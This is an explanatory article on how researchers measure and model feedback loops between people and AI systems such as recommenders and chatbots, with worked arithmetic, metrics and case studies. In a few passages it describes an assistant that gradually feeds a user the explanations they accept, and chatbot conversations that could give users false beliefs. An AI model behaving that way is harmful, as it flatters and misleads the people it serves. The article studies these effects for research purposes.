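# How to measure and model feedback loops between people and AI systems

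## What a human-AI feedback loop is, and why one pass differs from many

A human-AI feedback loop is a cycle in which an AI system's outputs change what people do, and what people do changes the system's later outputs. Online shops, social media feeds, navigation apps and chatbots all form such loops with their users. Researchers in computer science, marketing, urban studies and other fields often study whether a small influence on each choice grows, levels off or cancels out as the cycle repeats.

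For example, a video service might use a model, a program that learns patterns from past data, to predict how many minutes people will spend on each video. The service puts the videos with the highest predictions at the top of the screen. People watch more of the videos at the top, partly because of their quality and partly because of their position. The service records the minutes watched and then retrains the model, which means fitting it again on data that include those minutes. A system that selects or ranks items for users in this way is a recommender, and one full turn of the loop (output, human response, update) is a pass.

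Suppose a video service happens to overestimate, in the first week, how long people will watch cooking videos. It puts those videos at the top, so people watch them more, and the extra minutes seem to confirm the prediction. From the second pass on, the data on what people watched also reflects what the service showed them. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe the general case, in which users' choices make up the training data, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

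### How a loop closes

In the video example, the loop closes through retraining. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates this kind of loop in four steps, which are scoring, recommendation, user choice and retraining, and also lets users choose items without a recommendation. People can also return a model's outputs to its training data more directly. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an image-tagging model that learns from public photographs and their tags. Some users post new photographs with the model's tags, and the developer later collects these as training data. A female doctor whom the model tagged as a nurse is then labelled a nurse in the dataset too. Chatbot developers create another version of the loop on purpose when they train a model on people's feedback about its answers. The new model then influences the feedback people give next.

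A chatbot and its user can form a feedback loop without any retraining. Within a conversation, each answer depends on what the user has said so far, and the answers in turn affect what the user says next. If the assistant stores memories between sessions, the loop continues from one session to the next. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant picks up which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would pass them all. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not measured, that chat creates tighter loops than a social media feed because an assistant can rewrite content as well as choose among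 existing items.

The slowest feedback route is through people's habits. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that people who consult language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, may come to write and decide differently, and that later models will train on what those people produce. This differs from model collapse, the loss of information when models train repeatedly on machine-written text. Developers can fight model collapse by filtering out that text or keeping old data. Filtering doesn't help here because people wrote the text themselves, and keeping old data doesn't restore their old habits. Vocabulary typical of language models has turned up in academic writing and podcasts, which is some evidence for the first half of this loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say the full loop, in which people's more uniform output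 trains the next model, remains unstudied.

These routes run at very different speeds. One pass may take a minute through a conversation, a day or a month through retraining, and years through human habits. The phrase "after ten passes" therefore means little unless the researcher says which loop is meant.

### Reinforcing and dampening loops

In engineering, feedback is positive when the effects of a change push the system further in the same direction, and negative when they oppose the change. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare stress that the terms don't mean good or bad. The usual example of negative feedback is a thermostat, which turns the furnace on when the room cools and off when it warms.

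The lucky cooking videos are in a reinforcing loop, but navigation apps can produce a dampening one. Pedreschi and colleagues note that an "eco-friendly" route stops being eco-friendly if too many drivers take it. An app that uses current traffic data will then start sending drivers elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of repeated passes

The simplest useful model of all this tracks a single number. Let x(t) be the video service's prediction at pass t of how many minutes a week the average user will spend on cooking videos. Suppose people find 10 minutes' worth by themselves, through search or habit, whatever the service promotes. Suppose also that each predicted minute earns cooking videos enough prominence to bring in another 0.8 of a minute of viewing. Retraining then sets the next prediction equal to total viewing:

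x(t+1) = a + b·x(t), with a = 10 and b = 0.8

The feedback strength, b, is the fraction of a change in the system's output that returns as a change in its next output. The loop is at equilibrium when a pass returns the value it started with, which happens at x = a/(1 − b). Here the equilibrium is 50 minutes. Promotion brings in 40 and people find 10 by themselves, so retraining returns the same 50.

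Now the service improves its search page, and people find 11 minutes' worth by themselves, which raises a by 1. The successive predictions are 50, 51, 51.8, 52.44 and 52.95, approaching 55. The first pass adds the extra minute, the second adds 0.8 of it, the third 0.64, and so on. After n passes the total change is (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b), which approaches 1/(1 − b) as n grows. QuantEcon's *Dynamics in One Dimension*, an online economics lecture, derives the general formula with the letters a and b swapped.

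The table gives the change in x that follows a permanent increase of 1 in a.

| Feedback strength b | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 2.95 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | none |

The first column is 1 in every row because the one-pass effect doesn't depend on feedback strength. A study that measures only one pass therefore cannot recover the long-run effect, no matter how many users it has or how precise it is. Calculating the long-run effect also requires a fairly accurate estimate of b. An estimate of 0.8, give or take 0.1, leaves the long-run effect anywhere between 3.3 and 10. Even after a few passes, the measured effect can be well below the long-run effect, because stronger loops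 take longer to level off. With b = 0.5, the effect reaches 95% of its long-run value in five passes. With b = 0.8, this takes 14 passes, which is more than three months if the service retrains weekly. After four passes at b = 0.8, the effect has reached only 2.95 of an eventual 5.

When b is negative, the loop dampens the change. The change overshoots at first, then partly reverses and settles below its one-pass size, so a short study overestimates the long-run effect.

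When b is exactly 1 (and a is not zero), there is no resting point, and x climbs by a at every pass. When b is above 1, the formula a/(1 − b) still gives a resting point, but the system moves away from it, faster with each pass. The University of Toronto's *First-order difference equations* covers the remaining cases, including b below −1, where x swings back and forth by growing amounts. Real watch time cannot follow any of these patterns for long, because the number of minutes in a week is limited. A measured feedback strength above 1 therefore means that the straight-line model will soon break down and that something outside the equation will determine where the growth stops.

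The multiplier 1/(1 − b) also appears in less artificial settings. Suppose each round in the photo-tagging case adds m photographs tagged by humans and k tagged by the model. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total growth in a bias is at most (m + k)/m times the error that a single round of training can add. This factor equals 1/(1 − b), where b is the model-tagged share of new data. It is 2 when the two numbers are equal, and 5 when there are four model-tagged photographs for every human-tagged one. The actual growth may be much smaller than this limit.

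More complex simulations find a similar difference between one pass and many. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated users who receive suggestions from several kinds of recommender. Training a recommender once made the users slightly more alike, but the effect wore off. Repeated training made them more alike with each cycle, with no matching gain in how well the items suited them. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, reproduced the set-up with 400 trials per recommender in each of two modes. One mode trains the model once, after 50 start-up steps, and the other trains it at every step after the first 10. The comparison is imperfect because the model that trains once also begins with a longer start-up record. The results are also limited to what follows from how the simulated users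 were programmed.

### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the video service moves everyone to a new ranking in March, and watch time goes up by a minute a week. The new ranking may have caused the increase, or wet weather may have kept people indoors. To find out, we would need to know how much the same people would have watched in the same weeks under the old ranking. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, because each person gets only one ranking in a given week. If people could choose their ranking, comparing those who switched to the new one with those who didn't wouldn't settle the question either, because keen viewers are probably more likely to try new settings.

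Random assignment avoids this problem. A computer gives each user either the new ranking or the old one at random, with equal probability. Because the assignment doesn't depend on who the user is, the two groups are alike on average in age, viewing habits, and even traits that nobody recorded. The group with the old ranking can then stand in for the counterfactual, and the difference between the group averages estimates the effect of the new ranking. Some imbalance remains by chance, but it tends to shrink as the groups grow.

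In a feedback loop, each pass adds to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the new ranking. It includes the list a user would have seen tonight, the data their viewing would have produced, the model the service would have trained on those data, and the lists that model would have produced. An experiment that ends before the service retrains randomises only the first of these. If both groups' viewing trains one shared model, the new ranking also affects the control group through that model. This is a form of interference, in which one participant's outcome depends on the treatment given to others.

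### The families of method

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 articles by where their data come from and whether they compare groups. A researcher who analyses the video service's logs is doing an empirical observational study, or an empirical controlled study if they compare users who have the recommender with users who don't. Both kinds of study can also be done with simulated users. The survey counts a study as controlled even if an outside event, rather than a researcher, split the users into groups.

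Empirical studies record what real people did on real platforms, and with large and varied samples their findings may hold for wider populations. But each study covers one period and one set of conditions, and other researchers can seldom repeat it because the platforms own the data.

Simulated studies take few resources, and anyone can rerun them from the same starting point or change one setting to see its effect. They can also test situations that a city would be unlikely to permit on its roads. In one simulation of Milan's traffic that the survey describes, navigation apps cut emissions when about half the vehicles followed their routes and raised them when few or nearly all did. But simulations depend on strong assumptions. A simulation may not resemble the real system, and its settings can rule out the unexpected results that a researcher would most want to find.

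Observational studies, in which the researcher doesn't assign treatments, can cover very large populations under real-world conditions. But they have trouble establishing causes, because the people who saw a recommendation may have already differed from those who didn't, and errors in the records can also mislead.

Controlled studies can show that the recommender caused a difference, so Pappalardo and colleagues treat them as the standard to aim for. However, these studies require access to a platform's users and software, they are hard to adapt if conditions change midway, and their rules about who can take part may limit how widely the results apply.

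Researchers' methods depend heavily on the data they can get. In the survey, most research on social media and online retail uses empirical data, while most research on city navigation and generative AI, where companies share little data, uses simulation. Observational studies are more common than controlled ones in every area. Online retail has the largest share of controlled studies because retailers want to know what causes sales and one shopper's purchases rarely affect another's.

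Besides these families, there are mathematical models of the loop. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses linked systems of equations, one for the AI and one for each user, with each side's outputs feeding into the other. In its toy example, a viewer's attention span in the next period is half the present span plus the quality of the current video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If quality stays at 1, both attention span and watch time settle at 2. If quality is then raised permanently to 1.1, watch time rises immediately to 2.2 and then gradually to 2.42 as attention span increases. Slightly more than half of the gain comes after the first period, from the change in the viewer's attention span, without the service retraining anything.

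To build a model like this, a researcher must state exactly what affects what, and can then follow a design change over any number of passes. The results depend on the form of the equations and on numbers such as that one half, which is made up. Most of the content recommendation models that Dean and colleagues reviewed are used to anticipate or control effects, and few are used to monitor a running system. One reason may be that the available data are incomplete. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the records typically include what users chose but not what the recommender had suggested beforehand, and outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain. To study the loop directly, researchers would need data on the suggestions, the users' reactions and the retraining that followed for every pass.

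## Deciding what to measure

Suppose a manager asks whether the video service's recommender is narrowing what people watch. Before collecting any data, a researcher has to decide which loop the question is about, whose viewing counts, what to compare it with, and how many passes through the loop to follow. Two researchers who choose differently can get opposite answers from the same records.

### Which loop

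*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops into five types according to which part of a decision system the decision later changes. Its terms come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time.

A bank that uses a model to approve loans could have all five kinds of feedback loop. People it turns down may stop applying, which changes the pool of applicants (a sampling loop). A loan can change someone's ability to repay the next one (an individual loop), or it can change only their credit score (a feature loop). The bank learns who repays only from the people it lends to, so its decisions determine what training data it gets (a model loop). If it charges people more interest because the model rates them as risky, more of them will default (an outcome loop).

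Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately in a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. The recommender uses past clicks to predict whether a user will click on an item, and shows the item if the predicted probability is above one half. In every run except the one for the feature loop, one group starts with an average interest of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other starts with 0.3.

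| Loop | What the recommendation changes | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who stays on the platform | The less keen group shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | Users' real interests | The two groups move towards opposite extremes |
| Feature | The record of a user's past clicks | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappears |
| Model | Which responses enter the training data | Predictions soon become accurate for the keener group, and much later for the other |
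| Outcome | Whether the user clicks this time | Predictions settle about 0.2 too high for the keener group and 0.2 too low for the other |

In both the individual and outcome loops, people click more on what the service recommends, but their interests change only in the individual loop. Click counts can't distinguish the two, but a researcher could ask people about their interests, or stop recommending an item for a while and see whether clicks on it fall back.

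Sampling loops are hard to spot because the people they affect drop out of the data. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. Those speakers stop using the product, so the remaining recordings are from native speakers. Average accuracy among the remaining users may even go up. To catch this, researchers need a list of everyone who was using the system at the start.

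It also isn't obvious which of these loops to call reinforcing. The two groups in the sampling run began almost equal in size, so there was little imbalance to amplify. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles into a stable state and whether that state is desirable.

### Whose outcome

Pappalardo and colleagues divide outcomes into four levels. Individual outcomes are effects on users, and item outcomes are effects on the things they choose among, such as videos or products. Model outcomes are changes in the AI system. Systemic outcomes are collective effects, such as how evenly a whole population's viewing is spread. "Diversity" has three meanings, each at a different level: the variety of things one person watches, the variety of people who watch one thing, and the variety of everything watched.

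These can diverge widely. Suppose three people each watch ten videos a week, both before and after the service introduces a recommender.

| | Cooking | Football | Music | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben, before | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe, before | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| **Total, before** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana, after | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben, after | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Chloe, after | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
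| **Total, after** | 8 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a total is divided. It is 0 when all the shares are equal and approaches 1 when one of many items takes nearly everything. For one person's counts w over the d categories they watched, with mean count m, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* uses this formula:

G = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all ordered pairs i, j) / (2·d²·m)

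Before the change, Ana's counts are 8 and 2. The sum includes the difference of 6 twice, once in each order, so it comes to 12. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, so G is 0.30. Afterwards her counts are 4, 4 and 2. The differences, summed the same way, come to 8, the denominator is 2 × 9 × 10/3 = 60, and G is 0.13. Ben and Chloe get the same figures. Each person's viewing has become more even, and each now watches three categories instead of two.

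Jaccard similarity measures how much two people's choices overlap. It is the number of categories both people watch divided by the number that at least one of them watches. Before the change, Ana and Ben watch three categories between them and share only news, so their similarity is 1/3, as it is for the other two pairs. Afterwards, Ana and Ben watch the same three categories, so their similarity is 1. Each of them shares two out of four categories with Chloe, so their similarity with her is 0.5.

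| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual Gini | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Average Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gini of the four totals | 0.05 | 0.22 |

So each person's viewing has become more varied, the three people have become more alike, and viewing as a whole is more concentrated. At the item level, cooking has as many views as before but three viewers instead of one, while music has lost half its views. The average user's broader tastes don't make up for that loss to someone who makes music videos.

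Both measures can mislead. Jaccard similarity doesn't account for amounts. If all three people had moved to five videos of their favourite category and five of news, it would have stayed at 0.33 while news went from 6 views to 15. The individual Gini, in the form above, counts only categories the person has watched, so someone who watches only cooking scores 0, the same as someone who divides their time equally among all four categories. Trying something new can also make the score worse. If a person goes from 5 and 5 to 5, 4 and 1, their Gini rises from 0 to 0.27. If the researcher includes the unwatched categories as zeros, the Gini instead falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Researchers should state which version they use and give the number of different items beside the score.

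A lower Gini doesn't have to mean exploration either. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulated recommenders on music data, and with one of them the Gini fell because listeners spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

Moving between levels also causes errors of reasoning. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes two. One, the ecological fallacy, is to conclude that heavy internet users are more politically hostile because regions with more internet use have more hostility. The heavy users and the hostile people may be different people. The opposite error is to find a change in what individuals read and conclude, with no further evidence, that democracy has suffered.

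### Compared with what, and over how many passes

Viewing can be narrower than it was last year, narrower than that of people who ignore recommendations, or narrower than it would have been under another system. These comparisons can give different results. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, users who followed recommendations more often generally ended up with more varied consumption. But variety fell over time at any fixed adoption rate (the share of choices in which users follow the system's suggestion). It fell even when that rate was zero, so a decline over time doesn't by itself show that recommendations caused it.

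A company deciding whether to launch a new system usually needs to compare what would happen if everyone had the new system with what would happen if everyone had the old one, including how each would affect the training data. The difference in outcomes is the total treatment effect.

The number of passes depends on how often the system updates. A loop with a feedback strength of 0.8 needs 14 passes to come close to its long-run effect, but a four-week study of a service that retrains weekly covers only four. A service that retrains every two months may not complete even one pass in four weeks. If the study can't run long enough, the researcher should plan from the start to estimate feedback strength as well as the effect.

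The number of exchanges a user has with a chatbot doesn't show how much time they span. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who brings up signs of poor mental health ten times. Doing so within one conversation may reflect curiosity, but doing so over ten weekly sessions may point to something more serious. The amount of text is similar in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them using a dataset without dates.

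### Why studies of filter bubbles disagree

Much of the public debate about recommenders uses the terms "filter bubble", "echo chamber" and "polarisation". *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies, including work on filter bubbles. It classifies 76 as supporting the existence of echo chambers, 27 as having mixed results and 26 as offering little or no support.

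The studies often measured different things, so the 76 to 26 split can't be read as a vote. Many of the supportive ones looked for homophily, the tendency of like-minded people to connect with each other, in network data from one platform. Surveys that asked about people's whole media diet, including television and newspapers, tended to find little support. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may follow only fellow partisans on one site but hear the other side on the evening news. The choice of network also matters. One study of Catalan members of parliament on Twitter found separate camps in the network of their relations but not in their retweets. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that journals may favour positive findings.

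Definitions of "filter bubble" vary just as much. Stray and colleagues collected several, including a unique universe of information for each person and a decrease over time in the diversity of someone's recommendations. Anyone with a personalised feed is in a bubble by the first definition, but someone whose feed was narrow from the start isn't in one by the second. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reserves the term "echo chamber" for groups that have learned to distrust outsiders. Members of such a group could read opposing views every day, so a study of what they are exposed to would not detect the echo chamber.

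Some findings conflict because the studies measured different parts of the loop. Pappalardo and colleagues describe a YouTube study that used 100,000 automated accounts with various political leanings and found a filter bubble, particularly for right-leaning accounts. Another that they describe examined the browsing histories of 310,000 real users and found little evidence that YouTube leads people to radical content. The first study measured what the recommender offers a viewer with fixed habits, while the second measured what people actually watched. Stray and colleagues caution that tests with simple bots can greatly overstate how much extreme content a recommender would show real people.

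Polarisation has at least twelve definitions in the literature, according to Pappalardo and colleagues. Suppose four people have opinions at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. Later, the two on the left are both at −0.4 and the two on the right are both at 0.4. The distance between the average left and right opinion is still 0.8. The variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.16, which suggests less polarisation. But the four people now form two tight clusters with nobody near the middle, so an index of how clearly opinions split into two camps goes up. None of these measures captures affective polarisation, which is how much the two sides dislike each other.

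Stray and colleagues propose dropping the metaphors and measuring what the system shows, what people engage with, and what they think. For a suspected loop towards violent extremism on a video site, they would rate how extreme each video is and use the average rating of the recommended videos to measure what the system shows. Engagement is the probability that someone watches at least two minutes of a video of a given extremity when the site recommends it in a given position. A survey of sympathy for political violence measures what people think. These definitions narrow the question, but they give other researchers measurements they can repeat. Measuring opinion separately also prevents the common mistake of showing that a feed has become one-sided and assuming that its readers have too.

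### Measuring what chatbots do to people

Researchers who study chatbots often want to measure states such as dependence or loneliness, which nobody can observe directly. They can ask people, watch what people do, or infer the state from what people write.

Researchers who ask people directly usually use a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with a set of statements. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) lists items from one such scale, the LLM-D12. The item "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" is meant to measure reliance on the chatbot for confidence, and others ask about companionship. Answers to the items are consistent with one another, which makes the scale reliable, but a reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models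 Dependency* (2026) points out that most such scales come from research on addiction and measure symptoms such as withdrawal and loss of control. Someone who hands over all their planning to a chatbot may have none of these symptoms.

Existing dependence scales may not match people's own judgment of whether they are dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 called themselves dependent on AI. On average, even these 74 disagreed with the statements on the scales. The scales may be missing something, or young people may use the word "dependent" loosely. Several individual items did separate the self-described dependent users from the rest, so a scale with a badly placed cut-off might still be useful for comparing people. A single survey can't show whether it would detect a change within one person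 over many passes. How often people used chatbots also separated the two groups, but how long their sessions lasted did not.

People are also poor at reporting their own behaviour. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared participants' descriptions of their chatbot use with their actual chats, and only 12 of 52 people correctly named the role they gave the chatbot most often. Participants ranked "decision-maker" fourth among its roles, but it was the most common one in the chats. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) made a similar comparison for TikTok. About 60% of users gave a time range that matched their logs to within 25%, and nearly all the rest overestimated their time. However, about two thirds of those who misjudged how often they opened the app underestimated it. Constant errors would cancel out when a researcher measures change, but these errors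 may well shift as a habit grows and people stop noticing it.

Logs of behaviour don't depend on people's memory, which can be faulty. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measures reliance on a chatbot by whether people give the same answer as the chatbot, whether they check facts, and how their accuracy depends on the chatbot being right. The last measure is essential because someone who agrees with the chatbot on 90% of the questions it gets right may simply have known the answers. Agreeing on 80% of the questions it gets wrong is much more worrying. Logs don't show why people behave as they do, though. If people check less after six months, they may have become careless, or the chatbot may have improved enough that checking is no longer worth the trouble. A study of a changing system therefore also has to measure the system's accuracy at every stage.

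The third approach is to have a model score the text of people's conversations. This costs little to run and can cover every session, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such scores can fail on construct validity (whether the score measures the intended state) and content validity (whether it covers all of that state). A user who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. If people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest, this feedback could change their scores while their state of mind stays the same.

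The choice among these methods can change a result greatly. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters. When users had to pick one main purpose for using the site, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner". Among the 237 users who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

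These figures measure three different things, and the last one can mislead anyone studying change. The donors gave about 20 chats each. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of ordinary chats, a person with 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and a person with 40 has an 87% chance. Companionship would seem to spread merely because people chatted more. The share of chats that the classifier flags is a safer measure.

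A measure has to stay the same from one wave of a study to the next. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) asked Character.AI users for one primary purpose in its first wave. Many had several, so in the second wave users rated each purpose separately. The new question is better, but the answers no longer show how companionship use changed between the waves. Keeping the old question alongside the new one would have solved this with little extra effort.

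### The minimum record for each pass

Pedreschi and colleagues call for a record of recommendations, reactions and retraining. For a recommender, this record should include the position of each item, the items people ignored, and the choices they made without a recommendation. For each retraining, it should include the date, the data used and any other changes to the model. In a chatbot loop that runs through memory, the equivalents are the reply, the user's next message, and what the assistant stored, along with the model version.

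Without a record of what the system showed, researchers can't separate interest from exposure. Suppose clicks on cooking videos double from 100 one week to 200 the next. If the service also doubled the number of times it showed those videos, from 1,000 to 2,000, the click rate stayed at 10% and people were no more interested than before. Researchers also can't calculate the adoption rate, because they don't know which choices followed a suggestion.

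If people's reactions are missing, the data can show that a feed became narrower, but not whether anyone's behaviour did or whether people's choices caused the feed to narrow. The data therefore provide no evidence of a loop.

Researchers need the retraining record to count passes. Suppose a change to the video service adds 1 minute of viewing at the first pass, and the total gain after a month is 1.8 minutes. If the service retrained every two weeks, it made two passes, the feedback strength is 0.8, and the long-run gain will be 5 minutes. If it retrained every week, it made four passes, the feedback strength is about 0.47, and the gain will level off at 1.9 minutes. The viewing data are identical in both cases. Researchers also need the record of updates to tell whether a change in the feed came from retraining or from an engineer's redesign.

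Even a complete record of this kind covers only behaviour. To find out whether people's beliefs or well-being changed, researchers have to ask them, including those who have stopped using the service, at several points.

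## Learning from records of use

Few researchers get a complete record of suggestions, reactions and retraining, so most have to work with whatever a system or its users happened to save. Platform logs cover millions of people but usually include only their activity on one service. Donated histories, which people download from their own accounts and give to researchers, can cover years of a person's activity. Chat transcripts contain the system's output alongside the person's response. Large collections of text or speech can show changes in a whole population's habits, but not which people used an AI system.

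Records of use can show that two things changed together, and often which changed first. To show a feedback loop, the researcher has to establish that each influenced the other.

### Views that would have happened anyway

Suppose the video service's log shows 100 views of cooking videos, 60 of which followed a recommendation. Some of those 60 views came from people who visited the site for cooking videos and would have searched for them without the recommendation, so crediting the recommender with all 60 would overstate its effect. If 45 of the 60 views would have happened anyway, the recommender caused only 15, but if only 15 would have happened anyway, it caused 45.

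| | Most would have searched | Few would have searched |
|---|---|---|
| Views in the log | 100 | 100 |
| Views that followed a recommendation | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, views that would have happened anyway | 45 | 15 |
| Views the recommender caused | 15 | 45 |
| Views left if the service removes the recommender | 85 | 55 |

The log contains only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. A log of a million views has the same problem, because no entry records what the viewer would have done otherwise.

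The error also affects long-run predictions. Suppose the views that the recommender causes rise and fall in proportion to its prediction, as in the earlier equation for cooking videos. The feedback strength is then 0.15 in one case and 0.45 in the other, so a permanent gain of one view from outside the loop eventually becomes a gain of 1.18 or 1.82 views. Someone who attributed all 60 clicks to the recommender would use a feedback strength of 0.6 and predict a gain of 2.5 views.

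This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, here the viewer's interest in cooking, influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Confounding is almost unavoidable with recommenders because they are designed to suggest what people already want. Researchers can compare viewers with similar histories, but those histories may not show that one of the viewers bought a wok yesterday.

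### Sudden shocks to demand

Sometimes an outside event sends many people to one item for reasons unrelated to the items recommended beside it. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the event works roughly like random assignment. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, looked for such events on Amazon, using nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar. A code in Amazon's web addresses showed whether a visitor had reached a product by clicking a recommendation or more directly, for example through search.

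They began with products whose visits jumped in a day to at least five times the usual level. They kept a product only if direct visits to the items recommended beside it varied by no more than 30% of the size of the jump. Then they divided the extra clicks on recommendations by the extra visits.

Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of them lead to a click on a recommended title. After a television interview, it gets 1,100 visits and 42 such clicks. The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommender would account for only 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and the other 9 probably came from people who would have found the title anyway.

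These numbers are invented, but Sharma, Hofman and Watts found almost the same rates across more than 4,000 shocks. About 3% of the extra visits led to a click on a recommendation, and at most a quarter of ordinary recommendation clicks were causal. Recommendations of all kinds produced roughly 30% of the product views in their data, so if a quarter of those views were causal, they would make up about 8% of traffic. That agrees with an earlier randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

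The method assumes that steady direct visits mean steady interest, which can be wrong. An interview about a new book may also make viewers curious about the author's older ones. Some of them would have searched for the older books but saw them listed beside the new one and clicked there. Direct visits to the older books stay flat even though interest has risen, and the calculation wrongly attributes those clicks to the recommender. A stricter test for steady visits doesn't solve this, and it leaves mostly products whose recommended items get hardly any traffic.

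The result also covers only the people and products involved in shocks. Shocked products were more popular than average, and many were ebooks. The method estimates the recommender's influence on people in a single pass through the feedback loop, and doesn't measure what Amazon's system learned from their clicks.

### Before and after a release

A new AI model can reach millions of people on a known date, which gives researchers another natural experiment. If nothing else changed people's behaviour at that time, researchers can estimate the model's effect from a break in the trend. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to study whether people had picked up its vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues have since extended the work to April 2026.

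The researchers first had GPT models edit texts that people had written, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions. "Delve" scored at or near the top. They then looked for high-scoring words in podcasts rather than written articles, because a chatbot may have supplied the words in an article. After removing scripted shows, they had 824,634 episodes, totaling 737,083 hours.

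Words come in and out of fashion without AI, so each word needs its own counterfactual. Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method to build one for "delve". They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and weighted them so that their combined frequency tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. They then used the combined frequency after the release to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

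In science and technology podcasts, the frequency of "delve" was 44% above its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. In sports podcasts, it was 7% below. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls, though the evidence was strong for only 13. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, the high-scoring words showed no such rise.

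This design depends on ChatGPT not changing how often people use the comparison words. If it had made those words 10% rarer, a word that people used as often as before would look 11% more common. The earlier dates are evidence against the possibility that ChatGPT merely amplified words that were already becoming more common. So is an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Conversation with a chatbot can therefore change someone's word choice, at least for a few minutes.

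The podcasts also show how poorly an early trend can predict the long run. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample from all categories. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, so speakers may have started to avoid it. Newer GPT models also used it less, so people may have encountered it less often. Because the two changes came at about the same time, researchers can't separate their effects using the podcast data. Use of "meticulous" and "showcase", however, stayed above their controls.

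The same caution applies to studies that measure people's media use and attitudes several times and use linear equations to test whether each predicts later changes in the other. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* accepts such equations only as an approximation over a few time points.

The vocabulary study is good evidence that ChatGPT influenced how people speak, but it doesn't establish that their changed speech influenced later models. To establish that, researchers would need to know how much of this speech entered the training data and what the later models would have been like without it.

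A before-and-after comparison is much weaker when the people in the data may have changed too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could give the user false beliefs, or if the user hands moral judgments or important personal decisions to the chatbot. A language model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe form, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%).

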